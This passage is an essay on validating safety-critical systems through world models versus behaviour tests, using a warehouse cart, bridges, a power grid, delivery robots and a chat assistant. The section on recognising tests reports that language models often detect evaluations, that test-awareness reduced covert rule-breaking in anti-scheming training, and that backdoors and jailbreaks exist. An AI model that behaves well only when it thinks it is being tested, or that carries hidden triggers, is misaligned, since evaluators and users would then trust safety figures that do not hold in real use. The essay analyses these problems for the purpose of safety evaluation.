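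Established science can supply the strong prior evidence that Littlewood and Strigini ask for. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the fact that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They attribute the improvement to a deeper theoretical understanding of civil engineering, though better steel and regular inspection must have contributed too. Still, engineers can validate a new bridge without load-testing 3,000 copies of it, because a century and a half of use has given them confidence in the theory of structures.

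A less established modelling method deserves much less trust. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. For someone who began with no opinion about the method, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

If a method has produced ten adequate models in a row, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 92% chance that the next one will be adequate. Reaching 99.9%, which corresponds to the 10⁻³ chance of an inadequate model used in the earlier arithmetic, takes 998 successes in a row. The rule also assumes that the new problem resembles the old ones. The same calculation applies to methods for training learned policies, so the advantage goes to whichever approach has the longer record on similar problems, which for braking and bridges is physics-based modelling.

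Stated assumptions also give outsiders something specific to challenge. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to state precisely what it covers. Researchers can check published test results too, for example by downloading Waymo's crash data and repeating the count, but they can't use the count to work out how the cars would cope with snow. With a model of tyre grip, they could at least make a prediction and test it.

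### When the system can recognise a test

Testing a cart doesn't change how slippery the floor is, but warehouse staff may take more care when they see engineers present. Changes in behaviour during tests are a serious problem for language models, because many of them can tell that a conversation is a test.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell them apart. Given one test and one real transcript, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Both models and people did better on transcripts of an AI agent carrying out a task than on ordinary chats.

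A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and some evidence suggests that it does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained OpenAI's o3 not to break rules covertly, and covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model's written reasoning sometimes mentioned that it was being tested, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the improvement might therefore not carry over to real use. Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the exact figures are out of date, but newer models are probably no worse at recognising tests.

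The effect on the rule of three can be large. Suppose a system recognises a fraction r of tests and always behaves well in those. In the other tests, and in real use, it fails with probability p. The tests then show a failure rate of only (1 − r)p, so n clean tests support a limit of

3 / ((1 − r)n).

If the system recognises 90% of tests, 3,000 tests without a failure show only that it fails less than once in 100 uses, rather than less than once in 1,000. If it recognises all of them, no number of tests is enough. The calculation also requires the tester to know r, the share of tests the system recognises, which is hard to measure if the system might conceal it.

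Dalrymple and colleagues describe related problems that can arise even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested. Someone can plant a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that causes harmful behaviour, and make it cryptographically hard for anyone else to find. Users can also search for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet people found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. The rule of three assumes that tests resemble ordinary use, so it doesn't apply to questions chosen by an attacker.

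A gatekeeper that verifies each proposed action against a validated world model avoids this difficulty, because it applies the same check whether or not the network has recognised a test. The network may still find actions that pass the check only because the model is wrong.

### Where a model adds work

A policy has to be right only in the situations it reaches, but a model that serves every policy has to be right in all the situations any of them might reach. Suppose the warehouse presents 50 kinds of situation, and the team wants 3,000 tests of each. Validating the model takes 150,000 tests. A particular policy might keep the cart in 5 of those situations, so testing its behaviour takes 15,000. On these invented figures, and ignoring the effort of the proofs, validating the model takes less testing once the team has used more than ten policies. A team that retrains every month would pass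 that point within a year, while a team that installs one policy and never changes it would not reach it. If the laws of friction meant that testing 4 situations was enough to settle all 50, validating the model would take 12,000 tests, fewer than testing that one policy.

In *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1995), the statistician Vladimir Vapnik advised people with limited data to try to answer their question directly and avoid solving a more general problem on the way. The failure rate of one policy is a single number, while a complete model of even a small environment can contain thousands. A good policy can also be far simpler than its surroundings. A cart that stops whenever anything comes within 3.1 m doesn't need to distinguish a person from a pallet or predict where the person will walk next.

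This advice is most convincing where failures are common enough to count. The team has almost no data on a failure that happens once in a billion hours, but it may have plenty on friction, brake wear and sensor faults, some of it from other companies' machines. It can apply those data to the rare failure only through a model. The simplicity of good policies also matters less for very general agents, since Richens and colleagues proved that an agent able to reach many complicated goals must have learned a predictive model anyway.

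A model doesn't have to be complete, either. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much it can leave out. They fix a set of policies and a set of functions v that give each state a score. A model is *value equivalent* to the real environment if, for every policy and function in those sets and from every state, it gives the right average for

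reward at the next step + γ × v(next state),

where γ is the discount factor. If the scores depend only on the cart's speed and its distance from people, the model can ignore the colour of the pallets. The more policies and functions the sets contain, the fewer models qualify, and if they contain all of them, only models that match the environment exactly remain.

The team can therefore limit the cart to 1 m/s and dry aisles, and validate a simple model for policies that obey those limits. Or it can validate a model for any policy, which could serve every future cart but has to be right about almost everything. Covering more policies makes a model more reusable but harder to validate, so advocates of shared world models can't claim the full benefits of both reuse and simplicity.

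Separate tests of a model's parts also miss interactions. Suppose a tall, heavy load lengthens the cart's braking distance and blocks part of the camera's view. An engineer who tests the brakes with heavy loads and the camera with an empty cart will approve both. Driving the finished cart with such a load would reveal the problem even if no one had anticipated it.

Finally, the model's users have to validate the safety specification, which for the cart forbids collisions but not frightening people. Someone watching the trials might notice that people are alarmed and report it, even if nobody had listed that as a failure. Testers also need some definition of failure, as the death in Dallas shows, but theirs can be much less complete. Hatfield-Dodds explains in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that his testing library doesn't require a full specification, so a programmer only has to write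 down individual properties that should always hold. This advantage shrinks as the number of tests grows, because nobody can watch 300 million simulated trials. A program has to judge them, and someone has to specify what it looks for.

### What learning theory says about data

*The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Tu and Recht, 2019) compared how much data a learner needs with and without a model, for systems with linear equations and quadratic penalties. To estimate a given controller's long-run penalty, a learner that first fitted a model of the system needed less data than a standard method that used no model, by a factor that could be at least the number of state variables. For a system with 20 variables, that would mean a twentieth of the data or less. On some of the problems, the model also greatly reduced the data needed to find a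 good controller.

The gap in data needs between model-based and model-free learners can be far wider. In *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2019) constructed a family of problems in which a model-based learner needs an amount of data that grows as a power of the number of steps, while any learner that is model-free by their definition needs an amount that grows exponentially. To illustrate the difference at 30 steps, 30³ is 27,000 and 2³⁰ is about a billion.

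These two results do not show that models are correspondingly easier to validate. Both assume that the true environment is among the models the learner considers, which rules out the structural errors that validation is supposed to find. Both also concern average performance, and a controller that performs very well on average can still fail catastrophically once in a million hours. Finally, the results are mostly about finding a good policy, whereas someone validating a system already has the policy and wants to know whether to trust it.

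Tu and Recht's result on estimating costs comes closest to validation, because the controller is fixed. It supports the modest claim that when people already know the form of the equations, a small amount of data can be enough to estimate the parameters, which they can then use to predict behaviour they haven't observed. Braking fits this description quite well, although the team still has to check how much error its controller can tolerate, as Doyle's example showed.

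### A power grid, a delivery robot and an assistant

A controller for a power grid decides how much each power station generates and which lines carry the current. Operators can't let it learn from blackouts, and the failures they fear most are combinations of faults that may not occur for decades. A grid with 10,000 components has about 50 million pairs that could fail together. If each pair takes one second to simulate, 1,000 processors can test them all in 14 hours. The physics of current in a wire is well established, and engineers can keep checking the model against recordings of how the grid responds to each disturbance.

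For a power grid, the model is much easier to validate than the controller's behaviour, but operators still have to check it. In August 1996 growing oscillations broke up the grid of western North America and cut off about 7.5 million customers. *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt, 1999) reports that the planners' standard model did not reproduce those oscillations. Engineers were right to rely on the laws of electricity, but they had described some of the generators and customers' equipment badly. They could correct those descriptions with measurements, as they should be able to in a domain well suited to modelling.

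The maker of **a delivery robot among pedestrians** can validate a model of the robot's brakes and motors as the warehouse team does. For pedestrians, it could assume only a top speed. Suppose the robot travels at 1.5 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s² or more after a delay of up to 0.3 s, and must have stopped before anyone can reach it. It needs up to 1.8 s and 1.6 m to stop. In that time someone running at 3 m/s covers 5.4 m, so the robot has to brake whenever a person is within 7 m. On a busy pavement it would hardly move. At 0.5 m/s that distance falls to 2.7 m, which is workable in a quiet street, though deliveries would be slow.

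A tighter rule needs a prediction of how people walk, which the maker would do better to base on watching them. Counting injuries is practical because the robots are light and slow, so early failures are mostly bumps. If the public will accept one minor injury per million kilometres, the maker needs about 3 million kilometres without one to show that the robots meet that limit. A thousand robots each covering 20 km a day would take 150 days. The maker could start with a human minder beside each robot, and use the braking model to limit how hard the robot can hit anyone if its predictions fail. The maker would have to repeat at least some of the count after a major update, and a count from one city would be weaker evidence in another where children often climb on the robots.

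A conversational assistant affects the world mainly through what people do with its answers. Nobody has a sound and useful model of that, so tests of behaviour are the only broad evidence available. These tests can at least be run on a large scale. Suppose people start 100 million conversations a day, and the developer wants fewer than one seriously harmful answer a day, or 10⁻⁸ per conversation. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 million test conversations without a seriously harmful answer. Computers could generate that many, and a program could screen them. If the program wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 10,000, people will have 30,000 to check, which a large company could manage. But if the program overlooks a whole category of harm, the tests will not reveal it. The tests must also resemble real conversations so closely that the assistant can't distinguish them, and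 even then they won't cover determined attackers.

An explicit model can help when the assistant is able to act. Engineers know exactly how a file system responds to a command to delete a folder, so a gatekeeper can check that the assistant touches only the files its user has opened to it. Engineers can validate the model of the file system quickly by running the commands on copies. A proof about the files would not show whether the advice in them is any good. The developer would still need people to read a sample of the answers and monitors to catch some of the failures in use.
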